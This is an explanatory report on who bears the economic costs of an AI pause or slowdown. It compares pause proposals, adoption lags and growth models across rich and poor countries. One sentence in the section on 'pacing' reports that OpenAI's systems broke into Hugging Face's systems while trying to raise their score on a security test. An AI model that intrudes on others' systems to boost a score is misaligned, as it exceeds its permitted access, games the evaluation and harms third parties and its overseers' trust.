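# Who bears the costs of an AI pause across rich and poor countries

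## What is an AI pause, and what counts as its cost to a country?

An AI pause is a halt in training or releasing AI systems more capable than today's, either for a set time or until certain conditions hold. A slowdown, which its advocates now usually call pacing, deliberately reduces the speed of progress without halting it. Both apply to frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these systems.

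People who want a pause or a slowdown want more time because they fear that developers will lose control of their systems, that criminals or states will use them for cyberattacks and biological weapons, or that automation will disrupt economies faster than governments can respond. The usual objection is that the same systems may speed up medicine, science and economic growth, so a delay could hold back these benefits too. Rich and poor countries would not lose equally. A country with few doctors may have more to gain from a cheap diagnostic system than a country with many, but may also be among the last to get it. How much a country would lose depends on the kind of slowdown and on what one counts as a cost.

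### From the 2023 letter to "pacing"

The idea of an AI pause reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then the newest model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, according to Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024). The request concerned only the few organisations able to train systems at that scale. It did not cover products already on the market or AI research in general, as the institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

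Laboratories kept training AI systems after the letter calling for a pause, but an early reply to it set the pattern for later arguments about cost. *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a commentary from Brookings, a Washington research institute, begins its case with the benefits that a halt would delay in drug development, medical diagnosis, weather forecasting, education, and access to legal services. It mentions other countries only as competitors that would keep building.

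An open-ended ban on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would go much further. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for this purpose. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations (single arithmetic steps) and monitors those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The coalition would also track AI chips, and it would stop research towards superintelligence because better algorithms would let developers reach the same capability with less computing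 power.

The treaty would cap training computation below the amount used for some existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using such models, and the draft exempts narrow applications such as self-driving cars, but nobody could train a new general model with that much computation. The halt might last decades. Before lifting it, governments might ask for several years of success in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

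Other proposals fall between six months and several decades. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, wants to delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar plan a bill to ban superintelligence and to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has rules in place. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks. This definition affects the cost because much of the economic gain people expect from AI would come from such systems.

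The word "pacing" came into wider use in July 2026 with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. They worried that AI would soon do most of the work of building the next AI. That month, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had paused its own model training after its systems broke into those of Hugging Face, another AI company, while trying to raise their score on a security test.

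Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, turned the word into a plan that September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such coordination difficult.
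3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, but the rest depends on other companies and governments. Training would continue throughout. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's benefits.

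The sequel, published on November 30, 2026, reported a slowdown already under way. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to give itself time to improve alignment and protect the model's trained parameters from theft. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data. Anthropic's existing models remain on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*), so no current user in any country immediately loses anything.

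A pause at one company can set that company back more than it delays AI progress worldwide. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks, so the company will have less to catch up on in January. The setback for Anthropic itself may well be larger. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

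Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company may not use a markedly better new model to improve later ones. Lifland's median estimate is that this would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives a similar figure for superintelligence, but it uses the same AI Futures model as Lifland, so the agreement is weak confirmation. These estimates are the most useful for studying costs because economists would expect large income gains from AI that can do most office work.

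| Form | What stops | What goes on | Delay at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training of systems beyond GPT-4 | Existing products, other AI research | At least six months (never took effect) |
| Draft treaty, 2025 | Large training runs, research towards superintelligence | Use of existing AI, narrow applications | Possibly decades |
| Pacing plan, 2026 | Nothing outright | Training and release, at a slower rate | A year or two, if it works as Amodei hopes |
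| Waiting period of 60–90 days, 2026 | Use of the newest model in AI research | Research with older models | About 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar automation |
| Anthropic's delay, 2026 | One company's next pretraining run | The company's other research, all current models | 2 to 3 days |

Ten years is more than a thousand times as long as three days, so an argument about what "a pause" would cost Malawi or Bangladesh means little until the speaker says which row of the table they mean.

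### What a country loses

Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that a choice rules out. For a pause, the alternative is the path a country's income and health would have followed if AI development had continued at full speed. A country can grow in every year of a pause and still bear a cost if it would have grown faster without the pause. Nobody can observe that alternative path, so any figure for the cost of a pause depends on a forecast.

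In a hypothetical example, a pause costs each of two countries 1% of its income for one year. The rich country, with an income of $80,000 a head, loses $800 a head, and the poor one, with $1,000 a head, loses $10. Measured in dollars per head, the rich country bears nearly the whole cost.

But $10 means more to someone who lives on $1,000 a year than to someone who lives on $80,000. Economists allow for this with a welfare weight, which counts a dollar for more when it goes to a poorer person. A standard formula makes the weight proportional to 1/y^η, where y is income and η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Economists commonly set η between 1 and 2. The table converts both losses into equivalent dollar losses for a person in the rich country.

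| Measure of the loss per head | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Plain dollars | $800 | $10 |
| Weighted, η = 1 | $800 | $800 |
| Weighted, η = 1.5 | $800 | about $7,200 |
| Weighted, η = 2 | $800 | $64,000 |

At η = 1, a dollar in the poor country counts 80 times as much, which exactly offsets the difference in income, so the two losses are equal. At any higher η, the poor country's loss counts for more, even though it is still 80 times smaller in dollars. So "rich countries would lose most" and "poor countries would lose most" can both correctly describe the same event. Choosing η is as much an ethical judgement as a measurement, and the table uses average incomes, which hides the poorest people in both countries.

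Losing income is also different from falling behind other countries. In the example, both countries end up poorer than they would have been, but the ratio between their incomes stays at 80 to 1. If the rich country instead forgoes 5% of its income because it has more use for advanced AI, while the poor one still forgoes 1%, the ratio drops to about 77 to 1. The pause then narrows the gap even though it leaves the poor country poorer than it would have been without one. Fast AI progress could do the reverse, raising incomes in poor countries while rich countries pull further ahead. Which matters more depends on the purpose, because absolute income buys food and medicine, while relative position affects whether a country can compete for export markets and keep its skilled workers.

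The cost of a pause also depends on whether a gain is lost or only delayed. If AI would raise a country's income by a fixed amount every year from some date onwards, a delay of d years removes a share 1 − e^(−rd) of the gain's total value, where r is the annual discount rate. At a rate of 3%, a delay of one year costs about 3% of the whole gain, ten years about 26%, and three days about 0.02%. Critics who count everything AI might one day bring as the cost of a pause therefore overstate it, unless they think the pause will never end. However, the formula fails for anyone who dies before the gain arrives. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He lost the whole benefit of the cure, as does anyone who dies during a delay of a treatment that would otherwise have reached them in time.

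The costs described so far are gross costs, meaning the benefits a country forgoes. Net cost subtracts the harm that the pause prevents, so a country gains if its net cost is negative. Suppose the pause that costs the poor country 1% of a year's income also lowers, by one percentage point, its risk of a disaster that would wipe out a full year's income. The expected saving equals the loss, so the net cost is zero. Scher and colleagues make a similar comparison on a much larger scale. They concede that their treaty "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities" but hold that a race to superintelligence carries greater risks. Opponents of a pause cite delayed cures and supporters cite these risks, but neither point settles the net cost because the size of both is disputed.

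How much harm a pause prevents also depends on how people use the time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. If he is right, a halt in 2023 would have had a gross cost and few benefits to offset it, while the benefits of a slowdown now could offset some of its cost.

Some argue that a pause hurts poorer countries because it delays cheap medical, teaching and technical expertise where it is scarcest and protects the firms and states already ahead. Others argue that racing hurts them because it lets a few firms and states take the income and power that AI brings before anyone else can build, buy or bargain for a share. Both claims could be true, since a poor country might lose income under a pause and fall further behind richer ones in a race. Its government would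 then have to decide which loss matters more.

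## How does AI progress reach poor countries' economies?

A country loses from a delay in frontier AI only the gains that would otherwise have reached it. Suppose a new generation of models would raise incomes in California from 2028 and in Malawi from 2040. If developers release those models a year late, Californians start to miss out in 2028, but Malawians are unaffected until 2040. If the gains would never have reached Malawi, Malawians lose nothing from the delay.

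Frontier AI progress can reach a poor economy in four ways. Firms, farmers and government agencies can use AI themselves. People can buy imports that AI has made cheaper or better. They can benefit from inventions that AI helps researchers make abroad, such as a vaccine or a crop variety. And AI can change how much foreigners buy from the country. Most of the debate concerns the first, although the other three require less of the country itself.

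### Imports, inventions and exports

If AI lets a factory in South Korea make water pumps more cheaply, a farmer in Zambia can pay less for a pump without owning a phone or using AI. A country's real income rises by roughly the share of income it spends on imports times the percentage fall in their price. A country that spends 25% of its income on imports gains about 1% if import prices fall by 4%.

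*AI Meets Trade*, a modelling study of the OECD and G20 economies, finds that countries slow to adopt AI can still gain in this way. In its central scenario, AI raises annual growth in real income per head by 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points, depending on the country. The sample includes India and Indonesia but none of the 25 countries that the World Bank classes as low-income, its poorest group, so the figures may not apply to countries such as Malawi.

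Some gains from AI abroad don't lower the price of anything a poor country buys. Wingender, an economist at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), expects AI to have a large effect on the non-tradable sector, meaning goods and services consumed where they are produced. If AI halves the paperwork in a Chicago hospital, American patients may pay less, but no Zambian import becomes cheaper. A country can also lose on trade overall if AI lowers the prices of its exports more than the prices of its imports.

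Inventions spread between countries more easily than hospital services, because other countries can use a new drug or seed without repeating the research. But researchers tend to work on problems that paying customers have. Neglected tropical diseases cause roughly 12% of the global disease burden but attract less than 1% of research spending, according to *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026), a report from the nonprofit research group Rethink Priorities. Cheaper research will not correct this imbalance unless someone pays for work on those diseases.

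Countries differ in absorptive capacity, meaning the skills, institutions and infrastructure that let them use a new technology. *Technology and Economic Development* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson, 2026) presents a framework in which firms behind the frontier can adopt its techniques rapidly, but countries with low absorptive capacity are at a disadvantage.

A slowdown in AI could hurt low- and middle-income countries soonest through their exports. These countries supply about a third of the world's exports of AI-enabling goods such as chips, electronics and data-centre equipment, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. China, Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand sell the most. If AI companies ordered fewer servers, factories in these countries would lose sales within months, long before anyone could detect an effect on productivity. Low-income countries sell almost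 none of this equipment, but some sell the minerals that go into it. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, for example, dominates the world's cobalt supply.

AI progress may harm countries that export office work, and a slowdown would postpone that harm. About 1.3 million people in the Philippines work in call centres and other outsourced services. The World Bank notes that one large online freelance platform reported a 39% fall in jobs outsourced to developing countries in 2025. However, some studies find that AI increases outsourcing, and others find no effect. In South Asia, generative AI has cut monthly job listings by about 20% in the white-collar occupations it can most easily replace. Economists also worry that automation will close off export manufacturing as a route out of poverty.

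### The World Bank's lifeline

The World Bank, which lends to developing countries and advises their governments, is the most prominent optimist about these countries using AI directly. Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, said in *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) that "AI has thrown developing economies a lifeline, and they should seize it." The bank thinks AI could help these countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, because it supplies expertise they lack. They have too few doctors, agricultural advisers, experienced managers and skilled officials, and training more takes a generation.

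The bank also sees less risk to jobs in low- and middle-income countries, where generative AI could automate about 4.5% of existing jobs, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. It could make workers more productive in another 16.2% of jobs in the poorer countries, close to the 18.7% in high-income countries.

The World Bank's growth estimates are more modest than its description of AI as a lifeline suggests. They concern potential growth, the rate an economy can sustain when it fully uses its workers and capital. In the most optimistic scenario, AI raises average potential growth during the 2020s by 2.4 percentage points in advanced economies (from 1.2% to 3.6% a year) and by 0.8 points in developing ones (from 4.1% to 4.9%). Developing economies would still grow faster, but their lead would shrink from 2.9 points to 1.3.

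These figures come from a method that the economist Daron Acemoglu applied to AI in 2024. It estimates the gain in productivity by multiplying two numbers:

*gain ≈ (share of GDP that comes from tasks where people use AI) × (average cost saving in those tasks)*

If firms use AI in tasks that make up 5% of GDP and save 15% of their cost, national productivity rises by 0.75%. If those tasks make up only 1% of GDP, the same saving raises productivity by 0.15%. Using this method, Acemoglu estimated that the United States would gain 0.66% over ten years, though economists with more optimistic assumptions estimate much larger gains. When the method is applied to 52 countries, advanced economies gain more than twice as much as developing ones. About two-thirds of the difference arises because advanced economies use AI more widely, and most of the rest comes from differences in the kind of work people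 do.

The formula has two weaknesses as a guide to what a pause would cost. It relies on current rates of use, which are changing fast. It also counts only savings on tasks that people in the country already do, so it leaves out cheaper imports, new medicines and new industries. The estimates therefore describe the channel through which poor countries can currently gain least.

The bank's optimism is conditional on countries having reliable power, internet connections, skilled people, working institutions, and data in local languages. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 32% of rural schools lack regular electricity, 68% lack a consistent internet connection, and 89% of ten-year-olds cannot read and understand a simple text. The bank advises most governments to adapt existing tools to local needs rather than develop frontier models. It particularly emphasizes "small AI", its name for cheap tools that do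 one task and can run on a basic phone or a weak connection.

Gill's warning that the lifeline may slip away thus applies to governments that are slow to adopt AI. It does not imply that a country would lose the lifeline if developers in San Francisco slowed down. A government that connected schools to the grid during a pause could be better able to use AI after it than before.

The UN Development Programme is gloomier than the World Bank and warns of a new era of rising inequality between countries, as *What will AI do to global inequality* notes. The two forecasts are compatible, because in the bank's optimistic scenario poor countries become richer than they would have been without AI, while rich countries gain three times as many percentage points of growth.

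### Why poorer countries adopt technology late

The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's productive use in frontier economies, the countries that adopt it first, and equal use in a poorer country. The World Bank estimates that lower-income countries got the steam engine about 80 years after high-income ones, electricity after 40 years, and computers and the internet after 20.

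These figures measure when a technology arrives, not how much people use it. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri separated the two using data on 25 technologies in 139 countries. They found that new technologies reached poor countries sooner and sooner after rich ones, but the gap in intensity of use widened. A country may import its first tractor only a few years after its neighbour and still have far fewer tractors per farm a generation later. They conclude that the widening gap in use helped to drive incomes apart even as the gap in arrival times closed.

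AI seems to be following the same pattern at higher speed. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more than 70% of its traffic came from the United States. Within six months, middle-income countries accounted for half. Yet the share of internet users who had taken it up by April 2025 differed enormously:

| Country group | Internet users who had adopted ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| High-income | nearly 25% |
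| Upper-middle-income | 5.8% |
| Lower-middle-income | 4.7% |
| Low-income | 0.7% |

The World Bank infers these shares from web traffic. It probably overcounts users in rich countries, where one person may connect from several devices, and it undercounts China. Neither problem is large enough to explain a gap of about 36 to 1. The table leaves out people who are offline, so it understates the difference between whole populations. Coefficient Giving, an American grant-maker, cites Microsoft data on AI activity on Windows devices, which also show poor countries behind. Those data miss phones, the main way many people in poor countries get online.

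Firms show the same difference between trying AI and relying on it. The World Bank surveyed firms with at least five employees in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand. About 20% had recently used a chatbot in their business, compared with 34% in the United States. For more demanding uses, such as AI agents that carry out a series of steps or automate a workflow, the figures were 10% in the six countries and 24% in the United States. The survey covers none of the poorest countries. It also leaves out the smallest businesses, and more than half of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries are self-employed.

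Low wages are one reason for the lag. Suppose an AI tool costs $20 a month and saves a worker ten hours in that time. An employer who pays $30 an hour saves $300 in wages and buys it immediately. At Kenya's minimum wage of about $1.20 an hour, the same ten hours cost an employer $12, so the tool isn't worth buying until its monthly price falls below that.

This gives a formula for the lag. If wages in the rich country are W times those in the poor one, and the price of a given AI capability falls at a continuous rate g, the poor country starts to use it ln(W)/g years after the rich one. Here W is 25, so the lag is about 4.6 years if the price halves every year and about 31 years if it falls by 10% a year. In *Catch-up growth after AI*, Latham-Proença (2026) likewise derives a fixed lag from the falling cost of automation, and uses it to model incomes after transformative AI. Transformative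 AI here means AI that can change the growth rate of the whole economy.

The formula also implies that a slowdown could set poor countries back by more than the length of the delay. If the slowdown affects only the most advanced models, and existing ones keep getting cheaper, the lag before existing capabilities reach poor countries stays the same. If it also slows the fall in prices, for example by restricting chips, that lag grows.

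Falling prices do not remove the other obstacles to using AI. A free chatbot is useless during a power cut, and someone who cannot read gets little use from it unless it works by voice. Firms in developing countries tell the World Bank that they don't use AI, or don't use more of it, mainly because they lack information and finance. Firms with above-average management practices are also more likely to adopt AI.

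The type of work also matters, because today's AI is best at desk work. *AI and the global productivity divide*, an OECD paper, lists the small share of knowledge-intensive services first among the reasons poorer countries may gain less. But the type of work explains only part of the gap in AI use. An internet user in a high-income country is 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country, while the share of jobs where AI could be useful is only three times as high.

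Still, there is reason to expect a shorter lag than with electricity. People who already have phones and an internet connection can use a chatbot without a new factory or national grid. More than three-quarters of the firms in the World Bank's survey already used messaging apps, social media or standard office software. In Nigeria, 21% of firms that keep their records mainly by hand had adopted some form of AI, mostly chatbots on a phone.

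The World Bank concludes that the pace of adoption will matter more to developing countries than the pace of technical progress. In its scenarios to 2035, rapid technical progress roughly quadruples the share of jobs in these countries that AI could affect, while rapid adoption increases the share of people who use AI nearly twentyfold. If that is right, developing countries could still get much of the potential gain even with slower frontier AI development.

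The comparison is less decisive than it looks. Use can multiply by twenty partly because it starts so low. Adoption and progress also reinforce each other. People gain more from adopting a more capable tool, and adoption depends partly on progress because, for example, a model that produces fluent Hausa is easier to adopt in northern Nigeria.

### What intelligence is worth where other inputs are scarce

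Daniel Björkegren, an economist at Columbia University, argues in *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few* that a poor country might gain less than a rich one from the same AI. He builds on Amodei's idea of the marginal return to intelligence, which is how much economic outcomes improve when people can generate better ideas, process more data and apply more knowledge. Björkegren, Lagakos and VanVuren (2026) pose the broader question in *Will AI Growth Reach the Developing World?*

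Björkegren argues that the usefulness of AI depends on other inputs, such as data. An AI system can tell a shop how much stock to order, for example, only if the shop has good records to give it. He describes poor countries as less "digitally legible" because their markets, clinics, schools and homes seldom record what happens in a form that a machine can use. Access to data centres is a smaller problem, since people can reach them over the internet, but users still need reliable electricity where they are and an experienced employee who can check the answer.

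Companies now introduce AI by asking managers, analysts and engineers to build it into the work they already do, which Björkegren calls grafting. Companies in many low- and middle-income countries have few opportunities to introduce AI this way, because skilled knowledge workers make up less than 10% of the workforce there, compared with 41% in high-income countries.

He offers smallholder farming as a test case. He doubts that the returns would be large if millions of data scientists set out to help small farmers, because other things hold farming back. A farmer who gets perfect advice about fertiliser still needs the money to buy it and a road to bring it in.

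A simple production function shows where Björkegren and the World Bank disagree. Let output be Y = √(I × C), where I is the intelligence available, human or artificial, and C stands for everything that makes it useful, such as power, records, roads and capital. The return to a little more intelligence is then ½√(C/I), so what counts is the ratio of the two:

| | Intelligence (I) | Other inputs (C) | Return to extra intelligence |
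|---|---|---|---|
| Rich country | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Poor country, other inputs scarcer | 16 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Poor country, expertise scarcer | 1 | 4 | 1 |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, both poor countries have the same small supply of other inputs. In the one where expertise is even scarcer, AI is worth twice as much as in the rich country, and in the other it is worth half as much. The World Bank more often describes countries that lack experts, while Björkegren more often describes countries that lack the other inputs an expert would need.

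Wages offer some evidence, because employers pay for expertise according to what it earns them. A university education raises wages slightly more in lower-income countries than in richer ones, which favours the World Bank's view. Björkegren gives two reasons to discount this evidence. Educated people can often earn more abroad, so employers may have to pay extra to keep them. Some also work on rich countries' problems, for instance in call centres, so their wages reflect what expertise is worth in those countries.

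The answer probably differs by sector. A clinic with medicines but no doctor fits the last row of the table, while a farm without credit, irrigation or a road fits the row above it. A single estimate of a country's losses from a pause averages these cases together.

### Disease, climate and weak institutions

Development economists have offered three main explanations for why countries stay poor: geography, including disease and heat; weak or predatory institutions; and failure to move workers from farms into export industries. A Rethink Priorities report considers how AI would affect each of these factors. It synthesizes existing research, without new data or a formal model, and does not cover superintelligence.

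AI looks most helpful with problems of geography, such as disease and harsh weather. It can speed up the search for drugs and vaccines, help health workers read scans, improve tropical weather forecasts, and help breeders develop crops that withstand heat and drought. Many of these problems stem mainly from missing information, which AI is good at supplying. Earlier research by the group found that weather forecasts sent by text message raised crop yields in Sub-Saharan Africa by as much as 66%.

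A country can become healthier and more secure without starting to catch up with rich ones. Rethink Priorities compares AI with mobile money in East Africa. Access to M-Pesa, a phone-based money transfer service, reduced poverty and helped families through bad times. The evidence that mobile money raised productivity across the economy is much weaker, since most people used it for payments and few used it to build up capital. Growth figures alone would therefore leave out much of what people lose in a pause. For example, a family that keeps its harvest because of a better forecast is better off even if national productivity barely changes.

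AI's effect on institutions depends on who governs. A competent tax authority can use AI to find fraud, and an honest auditor can use it to check public contracts. The same tools achieve little where officials will not enforce the law against powerful people, and may even make a government look reformed when nothing has changed.

In authoritarian countries, AI could make matters worse. Facial recognition and automated monitoring of social media make it cheaper to suppress opponents, so rulers have less need to win support by providing schools and economic growth. Demand for minerals used in AI hardware can enrich armed groups and corrupt elites, as Myanmar's rare-earth boom did after the 2021 coup. If machines replace workers, elites also lose one of their historical reasons for educating the population and sharing power with it.

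Rethink Priorities concludes that the problems AI is most likely to ease may not be the ones that hold poor countries back. This judgement rests on the disputed view that institutions and industry matter more than geography. If it is correct, a pause would delay fairly likely benefits to health and farming, but it would also delay political harms that are harder to predict and reverse.

### Could AI supply what is missing?

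AI might provide the expertise that, according to the arguments for a long lag, a country must have before it can use AI. Kenya has two doctors for every 10,000 people and the United States has 37, so a system that let a nurse do part of a doctor's work would add more in Kenya. The World Bank reports that AI tools already help less experienced people do more advanced work in customer support, writing and programming. People who have never written code can now build an application by describing it in ordinary language. AI can also ease the shortage of data by turning scattered paper files and old documents into organised records.

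Björkegren has doubts about present-day tools, but he takes seriously the possibility that more advanced AI could help poor countries. An assistant that reformats spreadsheets is useful mainly to people who already work with them, while an AI that could plan and run a whole marketing campaign would be useful to a shopkeeper with little schooling. Full automation of knowledge work, which many people in rich countries fear, could therefore help less educated workers in poor ones. If AI became cheap enough, small manufacturers could also afford design work that once required a team of engineers.

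He adds that poor countries might adopt such systems with less resistance. They have fewer professionals whose jobs are at stake and fewer rules that reserve advice for licensed humans. Having fewer rules is also a danger, because a patient harmed by an AI system's mistake may have nowhere to complain.

*New Industrial Revolution*, from the Center for Global Development, a think tank that studies global poverty, describes two possible futures. If firms need expensive infrastructure to benefit from AI and cannot borrow to pay for it, growth stays in a few rich countries and global inequality rises steeply. If infrastructure is only a minor barrier and AI services spread widely, inequality falls.

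How far AI can shorten the lag depends on which inputs it can replace. It can replace some of the knowledge of a doctor, an accountant or an agricultural adviser and help create records, but it cannot generate electricity for a village, stock a clinic with medicines or make a minister enforce a law. Even replacing expertise requires local knowledge. One medical AI tool trained on data from high-income countries recommended far too many laboratory tests in Nigeria because it had learned what was normal in richer places. Wingender expects that better preparation and access would narrow the gap in gains between countries but probably not close it.

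If capable AI can replace scarce experts, poor countries have more at stake in frontier progress than their current use suggests. Chatbots reached 0.7% of internet users in low-income countries in 2025, so those countries would lose little if slightly better chatbots were delayed. They could lose far more from a delay to systems that could do a specialist's job by voice, in a local language and with little supervision, because such systems might also help later technologies reach them sooner.

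## How much income would a year's delay cost rich and poor countries?

Economists have published many forecasts of how much growth AI will bring, but hardly any estimates of what a year's delay would cost. Charlie_Guthmann (2026) asked an online forum about this in September, in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, after seeing no great analysis of it. The cost depends mainly on how much growth AI would have brought. Based on the forecasts in this section, a one-year delay could cost a poorer country between 0.04% and about 15% of its income in each year it feels the effect.

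### A model in which a fixed lag becomes a growing gap

The highest figure comes from a model by Latham-Proença, whose job is to make grants that help poorer countries grow faster. The model supports the argument in Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) that faster AI adoption in these countries is enormously valuable.

The model treats an economy as a long list of tasks, such as driving a truck or filing taxes, which either machines or people can do. If machines do a share f of the tasks, output is

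*Y = (K/f)^f × (L/(1 − f))^(1 − f)*

where K is the stock of machines and L the number of workers. Every task is necessary, so extra machines add less and less as long as people must do the rest. As f approaches 1 this bottleneck disappears, machines build more machines, and growth speeds up.

The cost of using machines falls steadily. At first few tasks are cheap enough to automate, then many are, and finally only the hardest remain, so f rises along an S-curve. In the central scenario, this takeoff lasts 15 years in frontier economies. Software and research change within a few years, while power stations, factories and regulation take about a decade longer.

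Growth then depends on u, the share of tasks once done by people that machines have taken over:

*growth + 5% = 7% × (23/7)^u*

The 5% accounts for wear and tear on machines. Growth is 2% a year before the takeoff, 7.7% when machines have taken over half of human tasks, and 18% when they have taken over all. The 18% comes from a scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which a fully automated economy invests 56% of its output.

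Poorer countries follow the same curve D years later. The central value of D is 10 years. Computers, mobile phones and the internet took six to eight years to reach these countries, and D includes a few more years because they use new technology less intensively at first. Coefficient Giving compares the two groups to cyclists riding 30 seconds apart. When the leader starts downhill, the distance between them grows even though the time gap stays the same.

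The scenario covers the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries other than China, which the model counts as part of the frontier. Their average income is $4,200. After 25 years it reaches about $22,000, compared with about $108,000 if there were no lag. Cutting the lag by one year is worth about $42.6 trillion in present value at a 4% discount rate, more than a third of annual world output.

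### From a longer lag to a pause

Latham-Proença does not apply the model to a pause. The figures below come from a new calculation with the same equations and central values, so any mistakes in it are not Latham-Proença's.

If frontier progress stops for P years and nothing else changes, the poorer countries' curve moves from f(t − D) to f(t − D − P). This affects their own income as much as lengthening their lag by P years would, but the effect on their position relative to rich countries is quite different, because the pause delays rich countries too.

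A one-year halt, which lengthens the lag from ten years to eleven, costs about $33 trillion over the same 25 years. That is about $6,000 a person, or roughly a year and a half of today's average income. The total is smaller than the $42.6 trillion gain above from cutting the lag from ten years to nine, because more of the loss falls after the 25 years end.

That assumes poorer countries make no use of the halt. They could spend it connecting homes to the grid, training people and learning to use the AI that already exists. If each year of the halt shortens their lag by c years, a halt of P years causes a net delay of (1 − c)P years.

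| c | Net delay from a one-year halt | Income lost in year 25 | Present value lost over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 year | 14.5% | $33 trillion |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 7.6% | $18 trillion |
| 1 | none | 0% | $0 |

Nobody has measured c, and it probably varies a lot between obstacles. For electricity, it seems to be near zero. *Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), an IMF study of sub-Saharan Africa, reports that about 35 million people there gain access to power each year, but population growth reduces the net gain to 5 million. About 570 million people in the region have no electricity, so a year's wait would barely change that number. Where people already have phones and mainly need to learn what AI can do, c could be much closer to 1.

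Extra time to prepare also offsets the cost of a delay only if the country would otherwise still have been held back by a lack of preparation when the new systems arrived. If a town would have had reliable power by 2030, and the AI it is waiting for would not have come until 2036 even without the delay, an extra year of wiring does not offset any of the lost income.

The loss grows with the length of the delay. With c at zero, a two-year delay would eventually cost poorer countries 27% of their income, a five-month delay about 6%, and a three-day delay about 0.1%. Their economies eventually grow at 18.5% a year in this scenario, and a delay means they reach each level of income later. The percentage loss is permanent if growth stays that high, but it disappears if the boost from AI fades, because the delayed economies then catch up.

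A mild slowdown that lasts for decades could delay full automation more in poor countries than in rich ones, whereas a halt delays both by the same amount. In the model, both the takeoff and poorer countries' lag behind the frontier get longer when machine costs fall more slowly. If costs fell 10% more slowly throughout, the takeoff would stretch from 15 years to 16.7 and the lag from 10 years to 11.1. Frontier economies would reach full automation 1.7 years late, and poorer ones 2.8 years late.

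### Rich countries lose first

The next table shows how much lower incomes would be after a one-year halt at the start of the takeoff, with c at zero.

| Years since the takeoff began | Loss in frontier economies | Loss in poorer economies |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.9% | 0% |
| 10 | 8.9% | 0% |
| 15 | 14.5% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 14.8% | 8.9% |
| 25 | 14.8% | 14.5% |

Over the 25 years, frontier economies lose an average of 9.5% of their income, and poorer economies lose 3.6%. Frontier economies also produce about $87 trillion of the world's $110 trillion in annual output, and the present value of their loss in dollars is about 20 times that of poorer economies.

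The poorer economies have 5.4 billion people, though, compared with roughly 2.8 billion in rich countries and China. Coefficient Giving counts a 1% change in income as equally important for everyone. By that standard, the frontier still bears the larger share of the loss in the first 25 years. The poorer countries' total overtakes it around year 30, and from then on they lose nearly twice as much each year as the frontier does. So whether a government expects rich or poor countries to lose more from a pause depends on whether it looks ten or 40 years ahead.

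Shareholders would lose money even sooner. *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026), by Bayesian Investor, a private investor, models a two-year halt from 2028 in which the S&P 500 index of large American companies immediately drops by about 28%. The investor describes some of the assumptions as fairly arbitrary, so the size of the drop is only an illustration. The drop is not an additional cost, because share prices fall in anticipation of income that companies would lose later.

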